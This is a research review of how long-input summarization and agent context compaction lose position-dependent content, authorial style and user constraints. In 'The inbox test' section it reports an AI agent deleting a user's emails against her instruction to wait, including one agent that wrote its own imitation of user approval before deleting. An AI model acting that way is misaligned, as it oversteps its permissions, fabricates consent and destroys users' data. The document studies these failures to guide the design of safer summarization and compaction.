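Most explanations of position bias involve the model's attention mechanism. Earlier work reviewed in *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) found that tokens at the start and end of the input get extra attention regardless of their meaning. Some of the first tokens also act as "attention sinks", which absorb spare attention even when they are unimportant.

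Models may also attend less reliably to the relevant part of a long text. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) examined attention in a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as it summarized four novels. For *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the model attended most to a chapter described in the sentence it was writing 86–95% of the time. For *Rookwood*, which has 51, the figure was 25–33%. None of this is enough to predict which part of a given record will be summarized poorly, because the shape of the position bias varies with the model, the task and the length of the input, as *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) points out.

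Favouring the opening can look like good judgement when a source puts its main points first. News stories usually do, so a summarizer that copied the first paragraph would do quite well on them. Elaraby and Litman found that the eight models drew mostly on the beginning and end of each source. In the computer-graphics papers they studied, the most important arguments were also in roughly those places. In the legal opinions they weren't, and the models tended to cover the important arguments less well the later they came. The correlations between position and coverage ranged from −0.09 to −0.37, and chance could explain some of the weaker ones.

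### The 2024 study

Wan and colleagues used six collections: two of scientific papers split into sections, two of news articles about the same event, one of related abstracts, and one in which each summary covered 100 documents totaling about 88,000 words. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, summarized the first five collections. For the sixth, the researchers reused summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

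In four of the six collections, the summaries were generally less faithful to the middle than to the ends. Coverage was also either lower in the middle or highest at the start. But with 100 documents, for example, Gemini was more faithful to the middle.

To test the effect of position directly, the researchers ranked the documents by their similarity to a human summary and placed the most important ones first, in the middle or last. GPT-4o then summarized each version. The table gives the faithfulness scores out of 100.

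| Source | Important parts first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| News articles | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Related abstracts | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| 100 documents | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

These results only partly support the claim that models neglect the middle. Putting the important parts in the middle gave the lowest score for news and abstracts, but the highest for both kinds of paper. By far the largest difference was in the longest sources, where putting the important parts last instead of first raised the score by 21.9 points. The small differences may mean nothing, because the automatic checker was weak. Its balanced accuracy on a benchmark of human judgments averaged 63%, where 50% is chance.

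Few of the remedies helped. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the middle improved faithfulness there in two collections, but on medical papers, telling it to focus on the top worked better for the middle. The three more elaborate methods all did worse than the ordinary prompt: summarizing each document and merging the results, updating one summary document by document, and combining summaries made from every possible ordering of the documents.

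Training may work better than prompting. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), training models on documents with shuffled parts could reduce their neglect of the middle, but their evidence and citations were worse than with ordinary training.

### Newer models

The position of a fact in the text now has almost no effect on whether a model finds it. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. In English, the gap between GPT-5.2's best and worst positions was 2.1 percentage points, compared with more than 20 for GPT-3.5 in earlier work. With 500 questions per position, chance could account for a good part of the 2.1-point gap. Models that reason at length before answering were also less sensitive to position.

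Models can still do worse on a passage in the middle of a text when the surrounding text resembles it. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a maths problem either in the middle of other material or at the end, and compared accuracy. When the other material was solved problems, three of four recent models lost at most 4 points in the middle, even at 64,000 tokens. When it was unsolved problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end restored nearly all the lost accuracy. This was a test of reasoning, and part of the difficulty was presumably knowing which problem to solve. Still, a record with a hundred similar notes about probes may be closer to the test with unsolved problems than to a search for one fact.

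Summaries lean slightly towards what comes first in the input. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found them slightly closer to the opening of the source on average, but only 4–8% clearly favoured the opening over the middle. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, ran a cleaner test by having Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed, in all six orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, while second and third place did not differ. Position explained only 4–7% of the variation in similarity, but the prompt had asked for a neutral overview that represented all sides fairly.

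The best recent evidence on long texts comes from Hicke and colleagues, who compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models. The novels averaged 147,000 tokens. They used software to match each summary sentence to the chapters it described.

| Summarizer | Chapters skipped | Average position described (0 = start, 1 = end) | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 22% | 0.54 | 990 |
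| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 0.57 | 1,187 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 0.57 | 696 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 45% | 0.54 | 591 |

The strongest models skip few chapters. GPT-5.4's longer summaries gave it an advantage, but Gemini missed hardly more chapters than the human editors did, with summaries about 70% as long. The models generally skipped more when the prompt gave only the title and author, and these figures include those prompts.

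However, the models gave extra weight to endings, and the larger models did so more. The human editors spread their sentences fairly evenly, even though endings matter in novels. This effect was much weaker when the models had only the title, so it seems to come from reading the text rather than from knowing the plot.

The largest models therefore now skip the middle much less, but they still favor one end. Nobody seems to have repeated Wan and colleagues' faithfulness test on 2026 models, so we don't know whether they still misstate the middle more often than the ends.

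### Moving the passages

Suppose we mark 20 items in each fifth of a researcher's record, have a model summarize it, and count the survivors.

| Fifth of the record | Items retained | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Second | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Fourth | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Last | 13 of 20 | 65% |

This looks like neglect of the middle, but the researcher may simply have put the main points at the beginning and end. To find out, we swap the first and third fifths and summarize again. If only position matters, the passages that moved to the front will now keep 14 items, and those that moved to the middle will keep 7. If only content matters, each set of passages will keep the same number as before. Suppose the result is somewhere in between:

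| Passages | When first | When in the middle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally first | 14 | 11 | 12.5 |
| Originally third | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Average | 12 | 9 | |

The original gap was 7 items. Moving a passage from the front to the middle reduces the number of items kept by 3 on average (12 − 9), and the other 4 come from differences between the passages (12.5 − 8.5). Position therefore accounts for a little under half of what looked like neglect of the middle.

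A full test rotates the record so that each fifth appears in each position once, which takes five summaries per record. It also needs many records, because with 20 items a difference of 3 could easily be chance. A model may also keep different items when it summarizes the same text twice, so summarizing the record repeatedly in its original order shows how much the counts vary when position stays the same.

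To test for misstatement as well, one can calculate the share of kept items that the summary altered. If the summary misstates 1 of the 14 items it kept from the front and 2 of the 7 it kept from the middle, it may be both omitting and misstating more of the middle, though numbers this small only justify a larger test.

Each piece has to make sense wherever it is placed. Dated notes, separate papers and whole interviews are easy to move, but half an argument isn't, and a correction should move with the claim it corrects. The judge can be sensitive to order too. When Wan and colleagues rearranged the source, a GPT-4o judge's accuracy changed by up to 7.8 points. Giving the judge one item and the summary is safer than giving it the whole record.

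### Where things stand in a researcher's record

Papers usually state their findings in the abstract and again in the conclusion, but caveats often come later or in less prominent places. The position-bias paper by Li and colleagues, for example, puts its limitations in an appendix after the references. A summarizer that favours the opening could represent the result well and leave out what the researcher thinks is wrong with it.

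In interviews and meetings, people often change their minds halfway through. A researcher might begin by saying that a probe reads a real feature, withdraw the claim under questioning, and finish by discussing next week's plans. At the retention rates above, the opening claim has a 70% chance of being kept and the withdrawal a 35% chance. If the two are kept or dropped independently, the summary will contain the claim without the withdrawal about 46% of the time (0.70 × 0.65). The emulation would then hold a belief that the researcher gave up in the same conversation.

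There is some evidence that summarizers underuse material from the middle of a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), a user supplied new documents at every turn and the model kept summarizing them. By the eighth turn, 20% of its citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for turns two and three.

Summarizers can also miss late material if it appears only once. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *GAVEL*, had 12 models summarize the files of 100 civil-rights lawsuits, which ran from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The five best models scored below 0.2 out of 1 on details of settlements, which usually come near the end of the file. They did much better on basic facts about the case, such as the filing date. Settlement details are also rare, so position may not be the cause. A researcher's last-minute reservation would be both late and rare, so a summary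 could omit it for either reason.

A bias towards the end of the text could even help an emulation if the record is sorted from oldest to newest, because the summary would favour the researcher's current views. The reverse order would favour views they held years ago, so the order should be chosen deliberately, and every item should keep its date.

### Chunks or a running summary

There are two standard ways to summarize a document that is too long for one pass. *BooookScore* (2023), a study of book summaries, calls them hierarchical merging and incremental updating. In merging, the model summarizes each chunk separately and then combines the summaries. In updating, it keeps one running summary and revises it after each new chunk. *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (2024) used both methods, as well as a single pass, to write profiles of characters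 in novels.

Suppose a 200,000-token transcript is split into ten chunks, and the researcher makes a claim in chunk three and withdraws it in chunk seven. With merging, the model summarizes every chunk separately, so it can't skip the middle of the transcript at that stage. But it summarizes chunk three without access to chunk seven, so it may report the claim as the researcher's settled view. The merge can correct this only if the summary of chunk seven mentions the withdrawal. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) proposes fixing this by bringing relevant source passages back in at each merge, beside the summaries or in place of them.

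With a running summary, the model still has its earlier account of the claim when it reaches the withdrawal. Older material may be lost, though, because anything from the first chunk has to be kept through nine revisions. If the model instead merges summaries two at a time, no material goes through more than four merges. In Wan and colleagues' test, the running summary tended either to stay the same or to switch to the newest document. In three collections, some documents in between were not matched to any summary sentence.

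Both methods add a modest amount of reading. With 1,000-token summaries, the model reads about 209,000 tokens for a running summary and 218,000 for merging in pairs, compared with 200,000 for one pass. Merging can be faster because the model can summarize all the chunks at the same time.

Dou and colleagues got much better coverage by updating a list instead of a summary. Their model went through each case in chunks of 16,000 tokens and added what it found to a checklist of 26 kinds of information. This recovered 28.2 percentage points more of the information in the human summaries than the five best models' summaries did. The list had an advantage because it had no length limit, but the result shows that a model could find much of the missing information.

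Wrong entries stayed on the list from chunk to chunk, and the model had to process each chunk separately for each of the 26 kinds of information. With the same underlying model, an agent that searched the files for each kind scored higher overall, 43.5 against 38.8, and used 59% fewer tokens. It found less of the information, but a larger share of what it reported was correct.

An entry in a researcher's record can also become wrong because the researcher changed their mind. Each entry should have a date and a pointer to its source, and a withdrawn claim should stay in the record with the withdrawal added beside it. Dou and colleagues suggest writing the summary from such a list, but they have not tested whether the summary would keep what was on the list.

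## Checking what happens to a writer's style

A list of dated entries could preserve every claim a researcher made and still read as if someone else had written it. Scholars often use stylometry, the measurement of a writer's habits, to work out who wrote a disputed text. It relies on features that writers rarely think about. Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" are useful because everyone uses them whatever the topic, but at different rates. Sentence length, punctuation and short character sequences such as "n't" or "ing" also help.

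### Measuring the distance

The simplest check is to measure the same features before and after summarizing and calculate how far apart the two texts are. Because the features come in different units, one divides each difference by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how much writers usually vary, and then averages the results. The best-known version, John Burrows's Delta, does this for the most frequent words. Here is an invented example with three features:

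| Feature | Researcher's notes | Summary | Standard deviation across writers | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions per 100 words | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Words per sentence | 12 | 19 | 5 | 1.4 |
| "But" per 100 words | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The average distance is 6.4 / 3, or about 2.1. If the features follow a bell curve, two writers picked at random differ by about 1.1 on average, so this summary is probably further from the notes than a stranger's notes would be. The distance between two batches of the researcher's own notes is also a useful comparison, because a person's writing varies from day to day.

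### Identifying the author

Another test is whether a program can still tell who wrote the text. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained two such programs on authors' original writing. One counted character and word sequences, and the other, LUAR, is a neural network trained to recognize authors. They then tested both programs on other messages by the same authors, before and after a model rewrote the messages to be clearer and more professional.

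| Source | Chance | Sequences: before | Sequences: after | LUAR: before | LUAR: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 2% | 81.0% | 42.5% | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Work email | 5% | 93.8% | 65.1% | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News | 4% | 91.0% | 81.0% | 71.0% | 70.0% |

The model that did the rewriting was tiny, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash lowered LUAR's accuracy on blogs by nearly as much.

News was different because each journalist covered a fixed subject, which made the author identifiable. The same could happen with an emulated researcher. If nobody else in the comparison works on probes, the program can identify the researcher's summaries from the word "probe", however little of their style is left. The other writers in the test should therefore work on the same topic.

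### Three models and 300 personal stories

The most detailed study of how recent models change style is *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026). GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 first-person stories averaging 244 words, including oral-history transcripts, Reddit posts and written recollections. Each model rewrote every story under three prompts, for 2,700 rewrites in all. One prompt asked the model to improve the story and preserve the meaning, one just to rewrite it, and one to improve it "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone".

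The table shows the average change in 13 markers of style when the prompt was to improve the story. The effect size is the average change divided by a standard deviation, and by convention anything above 0.8 is large.

| Marker | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text covered by the 50 most frequent words | −11.5% | −1.76 |
| Function words | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Vocabulary richness, based on words used only once | +32.7% | +1.74 |
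| Vocabulary diversity | +52.7% | +1.59 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Variety of three-character sequences | +3.2% | +1.37 |
| Repetition of vocabulary | −19.9% | −0.91 |
| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
| Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |
| Sentence length | +7.1% | +0.33 |
| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |

All three models moved every marker towards polished, formal prose. In one story, GPT-5.4 changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying". Contractions fell most in the transcripts of speech and hardly at all in the written recollections, which were more formal to begin with. A researcher's interviews may therefore change more than their papers.

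The models differed in how much they changed a story's style. The next table gives the average effect size for each prompt, ignoring direction, and the share of improved stories that van Nuenen could match to their sources by style.

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, keep the voice | Matched to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 | 1.7% |
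| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 | 1.0% |

For the matching test, van Nuenen compared each rewrite with all 300 originals and checked whether the closest in style was its source. Random guessing would find the source 0.3% of the time. Despite the low rates, anyone who read the rewrites could have matched them to their sources by content. The test measured style with only a few statistics, such as average word length and the variety of character sequences. It also didn't include a second story by each author, so it doesn't show how well the method works on unaltered text.

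The stories also became more alike. After Claude improved them, 45 of 58 stylistic features varied less from story to story. But the average distance of a story from the centre of the group fell by only 9%, so the writers' styles were still far from identical.

The stories were too short for Delta, which usually needs 2,500 to 5,000 words, so the main matching test used character sequences. Most summaries are also too short, so anyone testing a summarizer would have to pool many of them.

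### Traces of a native language

A writer's first language can affect their English even when they make no mistakes. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained two models to predict a writer's first language from a research abstract, with eight options that counted American and British English separately. The test set had 1,200 abstracts on language technology from three periods, with first languages estimated from the writers' names and affiliations.

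On abstracts from 2015 or earlier, the two classifiers had F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.72, compared with about 0.13 for guessing. The scores fell to 0.64 and 0.61 for 2016–2022, and to 0.62 and 0.60 for 2023–2025. Most of the decline came before language models were in wide use, and Utami and Sasano suspect machine translation was the cause.

They then had three models rewrite the abstracts, with prompts ranging from light proofreading to fully improving fluency. No classifier judged text that its own underlying model had rewritten. For the oldest abstracts, the scores fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, a large loss but still well above chance. After GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts, one classifier recognized only 53% of the Chinese authors, down from 92%. But when it guessed Chinese, it was right 92% of the time, up from 84%, so the most distinctive traces seem to have survived.

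The classifier's errors may explain some of the fall. It labelled far more abstracts as Korean after GPT-4o had rewritten them, and more than half of those labels were wrong. This is probably because the classifier had learned from ordinary abstracts and handled unfamiliar text poorly, not because GPT-4o made Italian authors sound Korean. A classifier trained on rewritten abstracts might find traces that this one missed.

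*PersonalBench* (2026) gives some support to that idea. It tested text that models had generated in the style of 50 authors. As measured by LUAR, the generated text was less similar to the author's real writing than real texts by different people are to each other. But when the generated texts were compared only with each other, they showed a clear trace of the author, with a score of 0.918 where 0.5 is chance. Some of that trace may be topic rather than style.

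### From rewriting to summarizing

The studies by Van Nuenen and by Utami and Sasano tested rewriting, not summarizing. A summary also discards most of the text, so it could lose more of the style than rewriting does, or less if the summarizer copies whole sentences. In an example from *Value Over Language Model* (2026), a sentence about a Christmas song was unchanged after condensing and reconstruction.

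Direct tests of summaries are few and small. De Souza, Barbosa and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Through Signs*, had three AI systems summarize three papers, asking for a quarter of the original length. Two systems, given no further instructions, always wrote about the author in the third person, and their summaries resembled each other more than they resembled the source. The third, Claude, had detailed instructions, including one to keep the source's wording for definitions, distinctions and conclusions. It wrote in the first person, as the source did, and stayed closer to the source's style.

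The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two uninstructed systems wrote only about half the requested length. But their changes in wording also affected emphasis. One paper was mainly about trust, and mentioned responsibility about 17% as often as trust. That figure was 60% in one of the uninstructed summaries and 16% in Claude's.

*Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of student privacy, comes closer to showing what disappears along with the style. One model summarized forum posts as bullet points, and another rebuilt the posts from either the bullets alone or the bullets and a template. The template blanked out the academic content but kept connectives, hedges, filler and punctuation. The researchers then trained classifiers on the rebuilt posts and tested them on real ones. The table shows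 how many points lower these classifiers scored than classifiers trained on the original posts.

| What the classifier predicted | Bullets alone | Bullets and template |
|---|---|---|
| How confused the student was | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| Level of thinking, from remembering to evaluating | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Subject of the post | 1.9 | 0.0 |

The bullets preserved the subject quite well but lost much of the evidence of confusion, and the template restored most of it. So the small words a summarizer treats as padding can show how someone is thinking. But the team designed the bullets to remove style, so an ordinary summary may lose less.

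Traces of the author also survived. With the template, LUAR's score for identifying who wrote the university posts was 22 times chance, compared with 70 times for the originals. Topic probably helped here too, because students tend to post repeatedly in the same course.

### Asking for the voice to be kept

Asking a model to preserve the writer's voice only partly works. In van Nuenen's study, the request reduced the average effect size by 32%. It limited what models added more than what they removed. The increases in emotion words and word length shrank by about 55%, but the losses of function words and first-person pronouns shrank by only 10–15%. The loss of contractions, however, almost disappeared. With Claude, the request made the stories more uniform, and 55 of the 58 features varied less than in the originals. Claude turned one plain account of messaging a stranger into literary prose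 with lines like "Maybe especially strangers."

Malik and Awan also tried a prompt asking the model to preserve the writer's voice. It helped with the surface features, but LUAR still lost most of its ability to identify the authors. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021, using an expert's feedback. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56%. When the students revised their own essays, the frequency of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

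Naming a specific feature in the prompt may work better, as it did with hedges. In *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024), an older model wrote no first-person sentences when summarizing papers until the prompt asked for them, which raised the share to 84%. But writing "I" is easy and doesn't make the rest of the summary sound like the author.

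### A tic and a method

The five-line note ends with "Hmm, no, go back. What would I see if this were false?" The question is a method of checking that an emulation can apply to the next result. "Hmm, no, go back" is a verbal tic, and another researcher might say "wait" or nothing and reason just as well. A stylometric test might still count losing the "hmm" as the bigger change, since it is more unusual than the words in the question.

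AI models have similar tics. When they reason at length, they often write "wait" or "hmm" as they start to check a result or try another approach, according to *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025). *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) suppressed such words in a small model and found that its accuracy on maths problems hardly fell. But *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that "wait" often accompanies a real reconsideration or a second check. These findings are compatible if the model can go back and check without writing such words. This suggests that a summary of a researcher's record can drop the "hmm" as long as it keeps what the researcher did next.

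Rewriting can also remove words that show reasoning. In van Nuenen's stories, causal connectives such as "because" and "therefore" became less frequent (effect size −0.47), while abstract nouns such as "realization" became more frequent. Asking for the voice to be kept prevented most of the increase in abstract nouns, but the connectives declined almost as much (−0.39). Some of the reasoning may have survived, since a dash can replace "because" and dashes more than quadrupled. But if a summary changed "I reran it because the loss curve looked too smooth" to "Concerns about data quality prompted a rerun", the emulation would not learn from it that an overly smooth loss curve can be a reason to rerun an experiment.

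In a more serious example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a student had argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked to fix only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also deleted "perhaps" but kept the conclusion, which no longer followed.

For an emulated researcher, it therefore makes sense to sort stylistic losses by what they would do to its judgment:

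| Loss | Example from the note | Likely effect on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions and punctuation | "don't" becomes "do not" | none |
| Tics | "Hmm, no, go back" disappears | none, if any change of mind is still there |
| First person | "I don't" becomes "the researcher doesn't" | little, if it is clear whose view it is |
| Consistent terms | "control" becomes "baseline" | possibly serious, because the two can be different things |
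| Connectives | "because" disappears before "the control shared training data" | possibly serious, because the fact may no longer look like a reason |
| Questions | "What would I see if this were false?" becomes "The researcher considers alternatives" | serious, because the emulation no longer has a specific check to run |

These ratings are judgments, not experimental results. Surface style might still help indirectly by prompting the model to think more like the person, but only a test of the emulation's answers could show whether it does. Preserving that style in a profile also doesn't guarantee that the emulation will write that way. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports that models still struggle to imitate the style of everyday authors.

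Style and reasoning also need separate scores. In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) grade simulated people on opinions, memory and logic, and separately on vocabulary, tone and syntax. The models they tested did best on vocabulary and opinions and worst on tone and memory, so matching one aspect of a person's style well is weak evidence that a simulation has captured their thinking.

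## What repeated summarizing removes during a long run

Most of the evidence so far comes from texts that a model summarized or rewrote once. During a long run, the scaffold may compact an emulated researcher's context ten or twenty times, and each new summary builds on the last.

### One compaction, step by step

Tirmazi and colleagues describe how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compacts its context. Most popular agents use much the same method. Compaction starts when the context passes a threshold set below the model's limit. The default is 90% of the window in UK AISI's *Compaction* documentation and 150,000 tokens in Amazon Web Services' *Compaction*. The scaffold then sends the model the whole history, followed by a fixed request for a summary, and replaces the history with the model's answer, which is often only a few hundred words.

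*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reproduces a prompt that instructs the model to combine earlier summaries with the new messages and to remove "stale duplicate detail". A rule from the first hour of the run could easily look stale by the tenth. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

### Why no summary can answer every later question

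A better prompt can change what a summary loses, but some loss is unavoidable. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, give a short argument for this. Write C(H) for the summary of a history H. There are far more possible histories than short summaries, so some pairs of different histories must have the same summary:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

If the right answer to a later question depends on the difference between H₁ and H₂, a model with only the summary can't work it out.

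Suppose a researcher tests a probe against one trained on shuffled labels because they never believe a probe without that control. In another history, they run the same control once because Dana suggested it. Both histories could produce the summary "The probe beat the shuffled-label control. Next: train a second probe." The second probe needs the control in the first history but may not in the second. The summary omits why the control was run, so the emulation has to guess whether to repeat it and will probably do what the underlying model does by default.

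A summarizer given the question in advance would keep the reason for the control. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate how long a summary has to be when the question comes later. They treat compaction as a one-way message from someone who has read the history to someone who must answer questions about it. The shortest summary that answers a given set of questions at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest such message. For some sets of questions, that is about as long as the original material. For example, an agent that must be able to say whether any given software package is in a project may need to keep the whole list of packages.

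They also tested Anthropic's compaction service, using Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the model 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, and told it in the compaction prompt that it would later have to say whether particular addresses had been on the list. Its summaries were under 2,000 characters. It answered 50–56% of the questions wrongly when it had only the summaries, no better than guessing, compared with 2% when it still had the full list. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for this kind of question, would have been wrong about a third of the time, so the length limit explains only part of the failure.

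The model instead described the list as containing many fake PayPal pages and a lot about Canadian hockey. A summary of a researcher can go wrong in the same way, by describing what sort of scientist they are and leaving out their particular beliefs. But a researcher's views are more closely related to each other than random web addresses are, so a summary should be able to preserve more of them.

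### Longer histories, same-sized summaries

One might expect a model to write a longer summary of a longer history. In Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, four open-weight models hardly did:

| Length of history (tokens) | Average length of summary (tokens) | Summary as a share of history |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 981 | 48% |
| 8,192 | 1,297 | 16% |
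| 32,768 | 1,391 | 4% |
| 98,304 | 3,015 | 3% |

When the history became 48 times as long, the summary became about three times as long. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one made little difference. Cim and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the models learned how long a summary should be from training examples, which often run to half a page or a page.

The summaries also varied more as the history grew. When gpt-oss-120b, the largest of the four models, summarized the same 4,000-token history ten times, the summaries' average similarity in meaning was 0.83, where 1 is identical. At 96,000 tokens, it was 0.62. Whether a summary keeps a particular remark therefore depends partly on chance, and one successful compaction is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

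Compacting earlier would give the summarizer a shorter history, which is easier to summarize, but the scaffold would have to compact more often, and each compaction could lose more information.

### Rules about how to do the task

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to *side constraints*, which are a user's requirements or preferences about how the model should carry out a task. A side constraint stays in force for the rest of the session or until the user changes it. Removing it leaves the goal the same but changes which ways of reaching it are acceptable. For example, "Email Sarah that I'll be late" is a goal, and "show me every draft before you send it" is a side constraint.

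The researchers wrote 15 side constraints, three of each of five types:

- **Action**: what the model may do, such as sending messages.
- **Information**: what it may reveal or read.
- **Process**: how it reaches an answer, such as always searching the web first.
- **Preference**: which of several equally good answers it picks.
- **Output**: the form of the reply, such as bullet points only.

They added each constraint to the user's first message in 50 long histories from each of three settings: an agent using tools, an agent researching the web, and ordinary chat. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still contained the constraint. A person labelled 50 of the summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's judgments, and the two agreed on all 50.

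On average, 17% of the constraints survived. That average includes two methods that don't ask a model for a summary, one of which just keeps the last five turns. Both retained almost nothing, and without them the average is about 23%. The table shows retention rates for the methods that did use a model. One prompt came from Anthropic's documentation. The other, called Pi, is used by OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and has a heading for constraints and preferences.

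| Model | Prompt | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Anthropic | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Anthropic | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Pi | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic | 54% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Pi | 88% | 98% | 7% |

The open-weight models kept 9% of the constraints on average and GPT-5.4-mini kept 50%, although its histories were more than twice as long (220,000 tokens instead of 100,000). In web research, the closest of the three settings to an emulated researcher's work, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints when the prompt had a heading for them. So in at least some settings, a model can keep nearly all of the constraints in a single compaction.

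The chat results are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues joined about 128 separate conversations on related topics to make the histories long enough. A summarizer might reasonably have treated an instruction from the first conversation as expired, even though it began with "For the rest of this session". Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, using the histories of agents working on those requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints, but that test did not include GPT-5.4-mini.

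Several things about the history and the wording affected retention:

- **Length.** With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 59% of the constraints at the start of tool-use histories of 50,000 tokens, and 36% at 100,000.
- **Location.** In the longer histories, the same model kept 36% of constraints from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. This differs from the position effects in single documents. Wang and colleagues think it happens because the request for a summary comes at the end, so the latest constraints are closest to it.
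- **Repetition.** Repeating a constraint helped a lot up to about ten times, and hardly at all beyond 30.
- **Wording.** Adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38% with the Pi prompt, and from 9% to 22% with Anthropic's.
- **Type.** Averaged over the three settings, every method kept process constraints least often.

The location and type results are bad for an emulated researcher because people tend to explain at the start how they want a job done, and such working rules are process constraints.

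Models also sometimes ignore old rules that compaction hasn't removed. Wang and colleagues also had gpt-oss-120b choose between a response that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. With the full history, including the constraint, it chose correctly only 59–71% of the time, compared with 46–51% when the constraint had never been there. When the constraint came straight after the summary, it chose correctly at least 93% of the time. Storing rules separately from the summary could therefore help both when compaction would remove a rule and when a long context weakens its effect.

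### The inbox test

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete or archive, and told it not to do anything until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the agent started deleting emails. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote, in a post quoted by Simon Willison.

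Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails. They told the agent "don't act until I tell you to", and compaction occurred at 100,000 tokens. Afterwards, a scripted user sent messages such as "Keep going" but never gave permission to delete anything. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted some after compaction in 30 of them. In one session, the request to *suggest* deletions appeared in the summary as a task to delete promotional and spam emails.

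The instruction survived compaction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%). This suggests that the missing instruction mattered, but the evidence is weaker than 100 independent sessions would provide. The researchers made 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, so the 25 sessions that kept the instruction came from just five summaries.

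Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email.

### Scores hold up while rules disappear

A builder who checks only whether the agent finishes its work could miss these losses. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran larger models on three long tasks: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding a program from its documentation and a working copy, and training a small language model. They varied the threshold for compacting the context from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run on average at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest, yet its scores hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores hardly changed either. But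 on the paper task, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 out of 1 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

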